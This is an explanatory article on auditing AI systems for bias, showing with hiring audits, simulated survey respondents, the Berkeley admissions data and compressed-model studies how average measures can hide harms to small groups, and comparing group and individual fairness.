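# Why average measures of AI bias can miss harms to minorities, and how to audit for them

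## What bias measures count, and the levels at which they can be read

Bias in an automated system is a systematic difference in how the system treats or describes people, tied to an attribute such as race, gender, age or religion. A bias measure expresses that difference as a number. Many are averages over a whole population, and an average can look good even when a small group or particular people fare badly. Finding those people requires an audit, a structured test in which someone gives the system known inputs, or studies its past decisions, and compares the results for different people.

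"Bias" can mean many things, so it is easy to worry about one and measure another. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found "racial bias" used for several quite different behaviors. In some papers it meant that a model associated African-American names with unpleasant words, which harms people whom others write about. In others it meant that a toxicity filter rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets, which harms people who write in that dialect.

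Designers therefore have to make some decisions before they calculate a bias measure. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, ask them to state which benefit or harm the measure counts, which attributes should not affect that benefit or harm, and which may. For a model that screens job applications, the benefit might be an invitation to a phone interview, which may depend on work experience but should not depend on race.

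### One hiring audit at three levels

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited fourteen language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, and the conclusions depend heavily on the level at which the results are read. The researchers took 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender. Only their names differed, with one taken from a list of distinctively White names and the other from a list of distinctively Black names. The researchers gave each model one posting and one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen.

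A population-level measure is one number computed over everyone. Gao and colleagues use the callback gap, which is the percentage of White-coded candidates who got a yes minus the percentage of Black-coded candidates who did, pooled across all employers, regions and occupations. For GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from March 2026, the gap was −0.14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.48 to +0.21. The audit detected no average preference for either group.

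A subgroup is a part of the population that shares one or more attributes, and dividing a population into subgroups is called stratification. At this level the auditor recomputes the gap within each subgroup, such as women or applicants for jobs in one region. The worst-group figure is the value for the subgroup that fares worst. Gao and colleagues also report a gender gap for GPT-5.4-mini (+0.11 points, again indistinguishable from zero), but they report race and gender separately. Two gaps near zero do not show how the model treats Black women, who form an intersectional subgroup because they share two attributes.

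At the individual level the auditor looks at one applicant, or one matched pair, at a time. Write *b* for the number of pairs in which only the White-coded candidate got a yes, *c* for the number in which only the Black-coded candidate did, and *n* for the number of all pairs. Then:

callback gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

share of pairs with different answers = 100 × (*b* + *c*) / *n*

The gap subtracts the two counts, so opposite decisions cancel. The share adds them. Calculating both from the counts that Gao and colleagues publish gives a different ranking of the models depending on the column:

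| Model | Callback gap (points) | Only White-coded candidate got a yes | Only Black-coded candidate got a yes | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |

Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google model, has a small but statistically significant gap in favor of Black-coded names. GPT-5.4-mini has none, yet changing the name altered its answer in 1,775 pairs, more than three times as many as for Gemma. An employer who looked only at the gap would pick GPT-5.4-mini, even though Gemma would be better for an applicant who wanted their name to make no difference. The name decided the outcome in each of these reversals, but race may not explain all of them. Swapping one White-coded name for another might also change a borderline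 decision, and the audit did not include that comparison.

### Four rates and two ideas of fairness

The callback rate is an example of an acceptance rate, one of a handful of quantities that recur throughout work on fairness. In the terms of *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, the ones an auditor needs most are these:

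- Acceptance rate: the share of people who get the favorable decision, such as a phone screen.
- Error rate: the share of people for whom the system's prediction turns out to be wrong.
- False positive rate: among people for whom the true answer is no, the share whom the system marks yes, such as unqualified applicants it passes.
- Calibration: agreement between scores and outcomes, so that of all applicants with a score of 0.7, 70 percent turn out to be qualified.

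An auditor can compute acceptance rates from decisions alone. The other measures require knowing the truth, in this case who would have done the job well, and nobody can know that about fictional candidates. It also helps to check which outcome counts as "positive." In hiring, a false positive is an interview for someone unqualified. In predicting loan defaults, where default is usually the positive class, a false positive may lead a lender to reject a reliable borrower.

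If a model is calibrated, 70 percent of all applicants who receive a score of 0.7 succeed. That figure might combine a success rate of 80 percent in one group with 50 percent in another half its size. The score therefore does not give any particular applicant's chance of success, though it is easily misread that way.

Group fairness requires some rate, such as acceptance or error, to be about equal across groups. Checking it means calculating the rate for each group and comparing the results, which the programming tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* calls disaggregated analysis. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the relevant respects be treated alike. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave this idea its standard mathematical form, a limit on how far the chances of two similar people may differ. GPT-5.4-mini accepts Black-coded and White-coded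 candidates at nearly equal rates, so it comes very close to group fairness on that measure. But if education and work history are what matters, it violates individual fairness in each of those 1,775 pairs.

### Being denied something and being portrayed falsely

The hiring example involves a harm of allocation, in which a system unfairly denies people an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or credit. A harm of representation occurs when a system portrays a group falsely or unfavorably, demeans it, or fails to recognize that it exists. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of a search engine that returned more images of men than of women for the query "doctor." Those results can affect what people believe about women and medicine, even though nobody lost a job through that search.

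The same 2023 paper associated language systems mostly with representational harms, because organizations did not typically use them to allocate opportunities. That reasoning is already out of date. Gao and colleagues point to a class action against Workday, which supplies AI tools for screening applicants to almost every Fortune 500 company. A Californian federal judge decided in June 2026 that the case could go ahead on claims that Black applicants, women and older workers had suffered discrimination.

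Bias measures often don't match the harms they are meant to capture. Of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it. Representational harm is also difficult to measure, because it is an effect on people and the auditor usually has only text. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates what a system does with words, such as stereotyping, from the consequences in the world.

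Auditors often score text with an automatic tool and compare the groups' mean scores. A difference in scores may come from the tool rather than the text. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes a tool for rating how favorably a sentence portrays people that gave lower scores to sentences about Muslims than to sentences about Christians, even though the sentences had a controlled structure.

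### How a language model stands in for a person

Representational harms matter most when a language model answers on behalf of people. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a person with stated attributes, and a group of simulated respondents is often called a silicon sample.

To simulate a survey respondent, a researcher writes a short description of a person, giving their age, sex, race, education, region and perhaps political views. The researcher then adds a survey question with its answer options, and the model replies. Because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, the same prompt can yield different answers. The researcher treats each reply as one draw from the answers that people of that description would give, repeats the process over many descriptions, and adds up the replies to estimate opinion in the population. *Instruction-Tuned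 Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes this procedure as standard but disputes the assumption that repeated replies behave like draws.

Researchers can collect a model's answers in different ways. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked some models for a single answer and, in a separate prompt, for a probability for every option. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that lets the model reply in free text, then converts the reply to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Researchers also have to choose the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, how much demographic detail to include and how to present the answer scales. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines these four choices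 because each might change the results. Two teams working from the same survey may therefore produce different silicon samples.

The term comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in a journal in 2023. The model it used, GPT-3, was released by OpenAI in 2020 and is now outdated, but the study's design remains the template. For each real participant in several large US surveys, the team wrote a first-person backstory from that participant's data, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican," and had GPT-3 continue the text.

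Real participants served a purpose here. The people whose writing fills the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model's unprompted answers reflect the wrong mix of people. Argyle and colleagues took the mix from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, and left only the answers to the model. If *V* is a vote and *B* a backstory, the estimate is

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*),

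where the survey supplies P(*B*), the frequency of each kind of person, and the model supplies P(*V* | *B*), how such a person votes. The correction works only if the model gets the second term right. Including the proper number of people from a small group does not help if the model has a wrong idea of how they answer.

Argyle and colleagues called a model's success at this "algorithmic fidelity" and tested it in three studies. In the first, GPT-3 listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and human judges thought a person had written 61.2 percent of its lists, compared with 61.7 percent of the lists people had written. The second study simulated presidential votes. For 2020, the simulated vote matched the participant's real vote 89 percent of the time overall but only 53 percent of the time among pure independents, little better than guessing between two candidates. The team noted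 that such voters are hard for anyone to predict. In the third study, GPT-3 received a participant's answers to eleven survey questions and supplied the twelfth. The researchers compared patterns of association across the sample and stated that they did not evaluate the match person by person.

Simulated people are appealing because they are fast and cheap to use. The word-list simulation cost Argyle and colleagues $29. Chen and colleagues describe product teams that use simulated people to decide which features to build, marketers who use them to test messages, and policy analysts who want to gauge reactions before committing money. The Colgate-Palmolive work covered 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. Political campaigns are interested in focus groups of simulated voters, the subject of a podcast by Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. In *Polling Without People*,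 Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried the method on polling for the 2026 US midterm elections. Pollsters have begun to test it too. The Pew Research Center's report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), was largely negative, with especially large errors for some subgroups.

An audit of simulated survey respondents can use the same levels as the hiring audit, with real people's answers as the standard of comparison. At the population level, the auditor compares the share of all simulated respondents who chose an answer with the share in a real survey. At the subgroup level, the auditor makes the same comparison separately for groups such as older rural women or Black Republicans. At the individual level, the auditor compares the answers of a simulated respondent built from one real person's description with that person's own answers. A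 false portrait of a group is a representational harm. It can also cause allocational harm if a company or government relies on it to decide who gets a product or service.

### The order of an audit

An auditor starts with the population-level measure and works out what harm it could miss. The auditor then decides whether the case calls for fairness to groups, to individuals or both. The next step is to choose the groups, which includes settling who counts as a minority in that population. The auditor tests the small groups and searches for badly served groups that nobody thought to name. If the system simulates people, the auditor compares the simulated people with real ones, first group by group and then as individuals. Repair and reporting follow, along with a judgment about how much the evidence can support.

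## How an average hides harm to a small group

A sentence such as "the model is biased against older applicants" usually describes an average tendency. Suppose a hiring model scores older applicants, on average, 2 points lower than equally qualified younger ones on a 100-point scale. This could mean that every older applicant loses 2 points, or that 95 percent of them lose nothing and the other 5 percent lose 40 points each. A 2-point loss might rarely change who gets an interview, but a 40-point loss would leave one older applicant in twenty with almost no chance of getting one.

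"The model is not biased" is no more specific, as GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero callback gap and many reversed decisions showed.

To see what an average can conceal, it helps to write it as a sum over groups. Take a population of *N* people, divided into groups that don't overlap. If group *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> members and an error rate of *m*<sub>g</sub>, it contributes *n*<sub>g</sub> × *m*<sub>g</sub> errors. Adding up the errors from all the groups and dividing by *N* gives

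overall figure = Σ *w*<sub>g</sub> × *m*<sub>g</sub>, where *w*<sub>g</sub> = *n*<sub>g</sub> / *N*.

The overall figure is an average of the group figures, weighted by each group's share of the population. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population and its error rate rises by 10 percentage points, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

The formula works for any mean or rate, as long as each group's weight is its share of the people included in the calculation. For a false positive rate, those are the people whose true answer is no, and a group's share of them may be quite different from its share of the population.

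### Dilution

Suppose a system serves 10,000 people, 95 percent from a majority group and 5 percent from a minority group. Its developer is deciding whether to replace its model with a new one.

| Model | Errors among 9,500 majority members | Errors among 500 minority members | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 475 (5%) | 150 (30%) | 625 (6.25%) |
| New | 380 (4%) | 225 (45%) | 605 (6.05%) |

The new model has a slightly lower overall error rate, but it is wrong about nearly half of the minority. Because the majority is 19 times as large, a one-point drop in its error rate outweighs any rise of less than 19 points in the minority's. A developer who chose models by overall error alone would have accepted the new one even if it had been wrong about 48 percent of the minority.

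The overall error rate could be 6.25 percent even if every member of the minority got a wrong answer. The minority would then account for 500 of the 625 errors, and the majority's error rate would be only 1.3 percent.

Reporting the worst-group figure, which rises from 30 to 45 percent, makes the problem obvious. Giving the two groups equal weight does too, because the average then rises from 17.5 percent for the old model to 24.5 percent for the new one. But the auditor can do either calculation only after identifying the minority.

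### Cancellation

Errors in opposite directions can offset one another in an average. This is a particular danger with simulated respondents, because a simulation can overestimate support for a policy in one group and underestimate it in another.

Suppose 90 percent of a population belongs to a group in which 60 percent support a policy, and the other 10 percent belongs to a group in which 40 percent do. Overall support is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 percent. If a language model prompted to answer as members of each group produces 58 percent support in both, the simulated total matches the real one exactly. But the simulation understates the majority's support by 2 points and overstates the minority's by 18, so a minority that mostly opposes the policy appears to mostly support it.

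The minority's error is nine times the majority's, and that is no accident. Write *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> for the errors in the two groups, each being the simulated figure minus the real one. The error in the total is their weighted average, so if the total is exactly right,

*w*<sub>1</sub> × *e*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> × *e*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and therefore *e*<sub>2</sub> / *e*<sub>1</sub> = −*w*<sub>1</sub> / *w*<sub>2</sub>.

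When the errors for two groups cancel out in an average, the smaller group always has the larger error, in inverse proportion to the groups' sizes. Everyone else outnumbers a group of 1 percent by 99 to 1, so an error of half a point in everyone else's figure, which few pollsters would notice, can offset an error of almost 50 points in the minority's. With more than two groups, the same rule applies to any one group's error and the average error of all the others.

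An auditor can prevent cancellation by dropping the signs before averaging. The mean absolute error in this example is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.6 points. The root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging and then takes the square root, gives more weight to large errors and comes to 6 points. Both figures show that something is wrong, but because of dilution they still understate the minority's error of 18 points.

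The simulation in this example erased a difference between groups. Flattening is a separate fault and needs its own check. It occurs when simulated members of one group differ from one another less than real members do.

### Composition: the Berkeley admissions data

The gap between two groups is the difference between two averages, which may weight subgroups differently. Different weights can create a gap even if nobody treated anyone unequally, or hide unequal treatment that did occur. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

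The best-known example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analyzed 12,763 graduate applications for fall 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. If men and women had been admitted at the same rate, 277 more women would have got in.

Individual departments made most of these decisions, so the researchers looked for the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments where a comparison was possible, four showed a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of only 26 women. Six showed a significant bias against men.

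The explanation was that men and women applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2 percent of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues illustrated the effect with two invented departments:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
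|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 400 | 200 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Social warfare | 150 | 50 (33%) | 450 | 150 (33%) |
| Both | 550 | 250 (45%) | 650 | 250 (38%) |

Each department admits men and women at the same rate. But 73 percent of the men apply to machismatics, which admits 50 percent of its applicants, while 69 percent of the women apply to social warfare, which admits 33 percent. The overall admission rate is therefore closer to 50 percent for men and closer to 33 percent for women.

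One remedy is to use the same weights for both sexes. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, did this for six large Berkeley departments with 4,526 applicants. Those departments had admitted 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. When they weighted each department by its total number of applicants, the rates became 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

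Even the corrected average obscures a difference between departments. The largest of the six departments admitted 82 percent of its 108 female applicants and 62 percent of its male applicants. Without that department, the corrected admission rate is 33 percent for both sexes, so the apparent advantage for women came entirely from that department.

Bickel and colleagues knew about this problem. They proposed a similar correction for the whole campus, comparing the number of women each department admitted with the number expected from its overall admission rate, and found that departments had admitted 60 more women in total than expected. They also warned that a corrected measure would still be zero if one department favored men and another favored women to the same extent, and that strong bias in a small department would barely affect it.

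The 9-point gap in the Berkeley case was real, although it is sometimes described as an illusion. Someone who wants to know whether admissions committees favored men should compare applicants within departments. But women had a lower overall chance of getting into graduate school, and Bickel and colleagues argued that their earlier education and socialization had steered them toward crowded, poorly funded fields. Admissions decisions can therefore be fair even when unfairness at an earlier stage has lowered women's chances.

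At Berkeley, the overall figure suggested a bias by the committees that was largely absent. The opposite case, where the overall figure hides a gap, is more worrying for an auditor checking how a minority is treated. Suppose a hiring model accepts 60 percent of majority applicants and 50 percent of minority applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 percent of majority applicants and 20 percent of minority applicants for office jobs. The minority is 10 points behind in both. But if two-thirds of minority applicants and only one-third of majority applicants want warehouse work, the model accepts exactly 40 percent of each group overall.

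The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that this kind of reversal can happen only if the attribute used to divide the data is related to both the outcome and the groups being compared. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, a larger share of confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Age was related to the risk of death, and the two countries' cases differed in age.

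An auditor who controls the inputs can rule this out by giving both groups the same mix of cases, as the hiring audit did with its matched pairs. Dilution and cancellation could still affect the gaps that audit measured. An auditor who works from a company's past decisions can't set the mix, so they must check how the groups are spread across jobs, regions or whatever else affects the outcome.

### Evidence from compressed language models

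Companies often compress a language model before deploying it, to save memory and make it run faster. Quantization stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision, and pruning removes some of those numbers or whole layers. Compression is a good way to test whether an average hides harm to a small group, because the same model can answer the same questions before and after.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied eleven compression methods to three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They measured bias as the percentage of test items on which a model gave the stereotypical answer a higher probability than the alternative. One of their tests, WinoBias, covers gender stereotypes about occupations.

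After one form of quantization, stereotypical preference rose by about 6 points on the items about men and fell by about 4 on those about women, so the overall change was close to zero. Removing 15 percent of the layers produced shifts of about +7 and −9 points, which again nearly canceled. The two subgroups are broadly similar in size, so similar shifts in opposite directions offset each other.

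The examples of dilution are more dramatic. In one pruned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, stereotypical preference on items about secretaries fell by 53.1 points while the overall figure fell by 2.2. The 95 percent confidence interval for secretaries ran from −77.7 to −14.1, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Because stereotyping fell, this is evidence that the model's behavior changed, not that secretaries were harmed. Wu and colleagues' example of a harmful change is a pruned version of Qwen-3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its stereotypical preference about people with Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points while the overall figure fell by 1.2. But the interval ran from −17.3 to +74.4, so there may have been no change at all. Both examples are also the most extreme of many noisy estimates across subgroups and settings, and such extremes usually overstate the true change. The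 opposing gender shifts are better evidence because they recur across several methods.

A larger study supports the general finding. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 datasets. They paired each answer with the same model's answer before quantization, so they could count individual changes as well as the net change. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13 to 14 percent of answers changed even where the overall bias score showed no statistically significant difference. On a dataset of conversations, 21 percent changed. However, another language model judged which of those replies were harmful, and its judgments were unreliable on some of the other open-ended datasets.

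Most of the changes were in answers where the original model had high uncertainty. These answers changed 10 to 20 percent of the time on most datasets, compared with under 2 percent for confident ones. A small disturbance can change a close decision in either direction, which would explain why so many answers changed without changing the total.

Hua and colleagues also show that averaging over models can hide as much as averaging over people. Across all the quantized models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1 points and biased answers about men rose by 1.6. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B alone, they fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 for men. The most extreme single results were a fall of 14.1 points for short people and a rise of 18.6 for men. The paper places this 33-point spread within the same model, but in its detailed results, the two figures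 come from different models, one 28 times the size of the other. The 17-point difference for Qwen 2.5 14B is therefore safer to cite.

### Average scores and who gets selected

Compression studies count answers to test questions, but in hiring, lending or admissions, the decision somebody makes with the model's output is what matters. A company with one interview slot might ask a model to score eight applicants and invite the one with the highest score. The other seven get no interview, however close their scores were to the highest.

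In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested whether common bias measures predict who loses out in such a contest. They had ten open language models score résumés for four real job listings. Each pool had eight candidates, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, with names indicating the group. The researchers simulated many rounds of selection and calculated how much less often each group was selected than White men. In a second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers, who were the reference group, and by learners from ten Asian countries and territories.

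The researchers then checked how closely each bias measure tracked the resulting gap in selection. They compared the most familiar measure, the average score gap (one group's mean score minus the other's), with the rank-biserial correlation, which ignores the size of scores. To calculate the correlation, an auditor pairs every member of one group with every member of the other, then takes the share of pairs in which the first group's member scores higher minus the share in which that member scores lower.

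The table gives the correlation between each measure and the gap in selection, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship. The "Qualified" columns count only candidates who deserved a place.

| Measure | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

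For résumés, the average score gap was practically useless for predicting who would be selected, but for essays it worked fairly well. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the scores' distribution explains the difference. Essay scores were roughly symmetrical, while most résumé scores were high, with a few extremely low ones.

For example, suppose three candidates from group A score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, and three from group B all score 0.70. Both groups have a mean of 0.70, so the average score gap is zero. But if one randomly chosen candidate from each group competes for a single place, the candidate from A wins two times out of three, which gives a rank-biserial correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33 in A's favor. The average hides this advantage because A's one low score offsets its two high scores, even though that low score doesn't help anyone in B.

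Average scores can even favor a group that is selected less often. An earlier version of the study, *The Mismeasure of Man and Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024), describes a Llama 2 model that gave Black and Hispanic men higher average scores than White men. Yet when the top two candidates in each pool got a place, White men were selected more often, by 7 points over Black men and 3 points over Hispanic men. It also reports that for two of the four jobs, the average score gap ranked the two most unequal models as the least biased.

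There are reasons to be cautious about the success of the rank-biserial correlation. It counts who outscores whom, which also determines selection by rank, so it ought to predict well. The selections were simulated, every résumé pool had exactly one candidate from each group, and the ten models are now old. The correlation also averages over pairs of candidates, so it could hide a badly treated subgroup just as a mean score can. More generally, a measure should resemble the decision it is supposed to predict. The 2024 version supports this. When the models compared two résumés directly instead of scoring each alone, an average of their preferences correlated with selection at 0.85.

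### The case for averages

Averages are still useful, mainly because they are stable. In the Qwen example above, the confidence interval for the overall change in bias was about 2 points wide, compared with about 92 points for Down's syndrome. Breaking results down also produces false alarms. The Berkeley department with the strongest bias against women had a result that chance alone would produce in 69 of 100,000 cases, but the chance of finding at least one such department among 85 was nearly 6 percent. Audits therefore need tests designed for small groups.

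Averages are also easy to calculate, because an overall error rate doesn't require data on people's race, age or disability, which companies may not have recorded. A single number makes it easy to compare models or follow one model over time, provided the population stays the same. If the minority in the dilution example grew from 5 to 20 percent of the population, the old model's overall error would rise from 6.25 to 10 percent although the model hadn't changed.

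The mean may be enough for a rough comparison of models. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had language models judge the harmfulness of eleven models' replies to 901 socially sensitive prompts. They argue for looking at the worst 5 percent of replies rather than the mean. Those replies were far worse than average, but in the published scores, both measures rank the models in almost the same order, with only two neighboring models swapped. The study concerns prompts rather than groups of people, so it doesn't show that averages would rank models correctly for a minority.

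An average is also more reliable as evidence of harm than as evidence that no group is harmed. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest group figures. If the overall error rate is 20 percent, at least one group has an error rate of 20 percent or more, but if it is 2 percent, we can be sure only that some group, probably a large one, has an error rate of 2 percent or less.

Finally, the overall figure is sometimes what people need to know. A pollster who wants only the national result can use a simulation that gets 58 percent right, if there is reason to expect the errors to cancel again. Bickel and colleagues thought it legitimate to ask about bias across the whole campus, since the university operates under common rules and answers to the public as one institution. If the aim is to minimize mistakes, the new model in the dilution example is better, with 20 fewer per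 10,000 people. Deciding whether that justifies 75 more mistakes in a group of 500 requires a judgment about fairness.

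## Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

Judging whether a system is fair depends partly on whom the employer, lender or public agency using it owes fairness to. An auditor should compare rates between groups if the organization owes fairness to groups, and compare how the system treats similar people if the organization owes fairness to each person. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same applicant, so the auditor has to decide which to make, or whether to make both, before choosing a measure.

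### Similar people, similar chances

The definition of individual fairness by Dwork and colleagues starts with a distance between any two people, *d*(*x*, *y*). It runs from 0, for people who are alike in everything that matters to the decision, to 1, for people who have nothing relevant in common. The distance depends on the task, since two people may be very similar as borrowers and very different as surgeons. If *M*(*x*) stands for the chances that a system gives person *x* of each possible outcome, the condition is

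*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair of people,

where *D* is half the sum of the differences between their chances, ignoring signs. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* is simply the difference between their chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 60 percent chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 55 and 65 percent.

The condition only limits differences, so a rule that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies it, even if that chance is zero. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the organization state how bad each possible decision would be for it, then look for the least bad rule that satisfies the condition.

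The condition also rules out fixed cutoffs, which most people consider normal. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their test scores divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with scores of 79 and 80 are then 0.05 apart, but a cutoff of 80 guarantees the second an interview and gives the first no chance of one. To comply, the employer would need a lottery in which each extra point raised an applicant's chance by no more than 5 percentage points. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses a more lenient version that lets the difference in treatment exceed the distance by a small constant, but a fixed cutoff would fail that too.

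The condition compares chances, so one answer per person is weak evidence about a language model that answers partly at random. Some of the reversed decisions in the hiring audit may have been luck, and the model might have undone them on a second try. Asking about each candidate 20 times would give a better estimate of the chances.

### What equal rates cost and what they protect

Suppose an employer has 60 interviews to offer and 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Their test scores are as follows:

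| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 85 or more | 30 | 12 |
| 80 to 84 | 10 | 8 |
| 75 to 79 | 15 | 10 |
| Below 75 | 45 | 70 |

With a single cutoff of 80, the employer interviews 40 people from group A and 20 from group B. To interview 30 percent of each group, it must raise the cutoff to 85 for A and lower it to 75 for B. Ten people in A with scores of 80 to 84 then lose their interviews to ten people in B with scores of 75 to 79. An applicant from A with a score of 84 gets a rejection, while an applicant from B with a score of 75 gets an interview. (The employer could also equalize the rates by interviewing only 20 people from each group, which would help nobody.)

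If the scores measure what the job requires, the applicant who scored 84 has a reasonable complaint. Equal rates don't guarantee good treatment for members of group B either. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer that deliberately interviews a minority's least qualified members, then points to their failure as a reason not to hire from that group. An employer can also do harm through ignorance. If the most talented members of one group study engineering and those of another study finance, an employer that recruits only from finance will overlook the best people in the first group, even if its selection rates are equal. Equal rates for a whole group also don't guarantee equal rates for its subgroups. Requiring parity for many subgroups at once is a middle position between group and individual fairness.

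But individual fairness can fail a group too. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender whose distance measure places people with good credit very far from people with poor credit. A minority makes up 10 percent of the population, and 90 percent of its members have poor credit, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The lender can offer the two credit groups different loans and still treat similar people similarly. A lender that disliked the minority could also replace the less attractive offer with a hostile message designed to drive people away. It would lose most of its minority customers and few of the others while still satisfying individual fairness.

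Dwork and colleagues also worked out how much two groups' acceptance rates can differ under their condition. If the groups are the same size, each member of one can be paired with a member of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The acceptance rates can't differ by more than that average. If everyone in B scored 4 points below a counterpart in A, and distance is again the score difference divided by 20, the average would be 0.2 and the gap could be at most 20 percentage points. Individual fairness therefore leads to nearly equal rates when the groups are similar in the relevant respects, but allows large gaps when they aren't.

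For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise called fair affirmative action. It requires equal rates, keeps the condition within each group, and relaxes it between groups as little as possible. The two cutoffs in the interview example have a similar effect, because no applicant loses an interview to a lower-scoring member of the same group.

The moral case for looking at groups is that disadvantage often follows group lines and may not show in any one person's file. A single rejected applicant can rarely prove discrimination, but a rejection rate twice as high as another group's gives investigators a disparity to explain. The moral case for looking at individuals is that a person who needs a job or a loan gains nothing when someone else of the same race or sex gets one.

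### Who supplies the similarity measure

The main objection to individual fairness is that somebody has to specify how similar any two people are. An auditor can calculate selection rates from a list of decisions and group labels, but measuring similarity requires a judgment about every pair of people, and 200 applicants make 19,900 pairs. Dwork and colleagues themselves call this requirement one of the most challenging aspects of their work.

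One reply is that organizations already use such measures without publishing them. Lenders use credit scores, and some colleges combine grades and test scores into one number. Dwork and colleagues want these measures to be public, open to debate and, ideally, set by someone other than the organization making the decisions, such as a regulator or a civil rights group. That would make a measure easier to challenge but wouldn't make it correct. If a credit score understates how reliably minority borrowers repay, a lender can follow it exactly and still turn away minority applicants who would have repaid.

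Another reply is to learn the similarity measure. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes methods that infer similarity from data, and one that asks a panel of ethical experts to compare pairs of candidates. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) points to a related proposal that relies on a human arbiter. Other researchers do without a similarity measure and require only that a less qualified person never be favored over a more qualified one, but then someone has to know who is more qualified. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* states that no method based on samples can guarantee the similarity condition for every pair in a population, and proves a weaker guarantee instead.

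An auditor can find unfairness to individuals without a full similarity measure. Almost any sensible measure would put two applicants at distance zero if they differ only in their names, so comparing how a system treats such matched pairs can reveal unfairness. Matched pairs can't certify that a system is fair, because they don't test harder comparisons, such as one between an applicant with better grades and one with more experience.

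### Is the conflict only apparent?

The harder comparisons are where Binns thinks people misunderstand the conflict. "Treat like cases alike" is an old principle, which Binns traces to Aristotle, but it is empty until someone decides which likenesses count. To do that, people need a view about why groups differ. Binns argues that this view determines the right measure, and that both families of measure offer a version for each view:

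| Assumed cause of a gap between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people's unadjusted records | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Compare records after adjusting for group | Equal selection rates |

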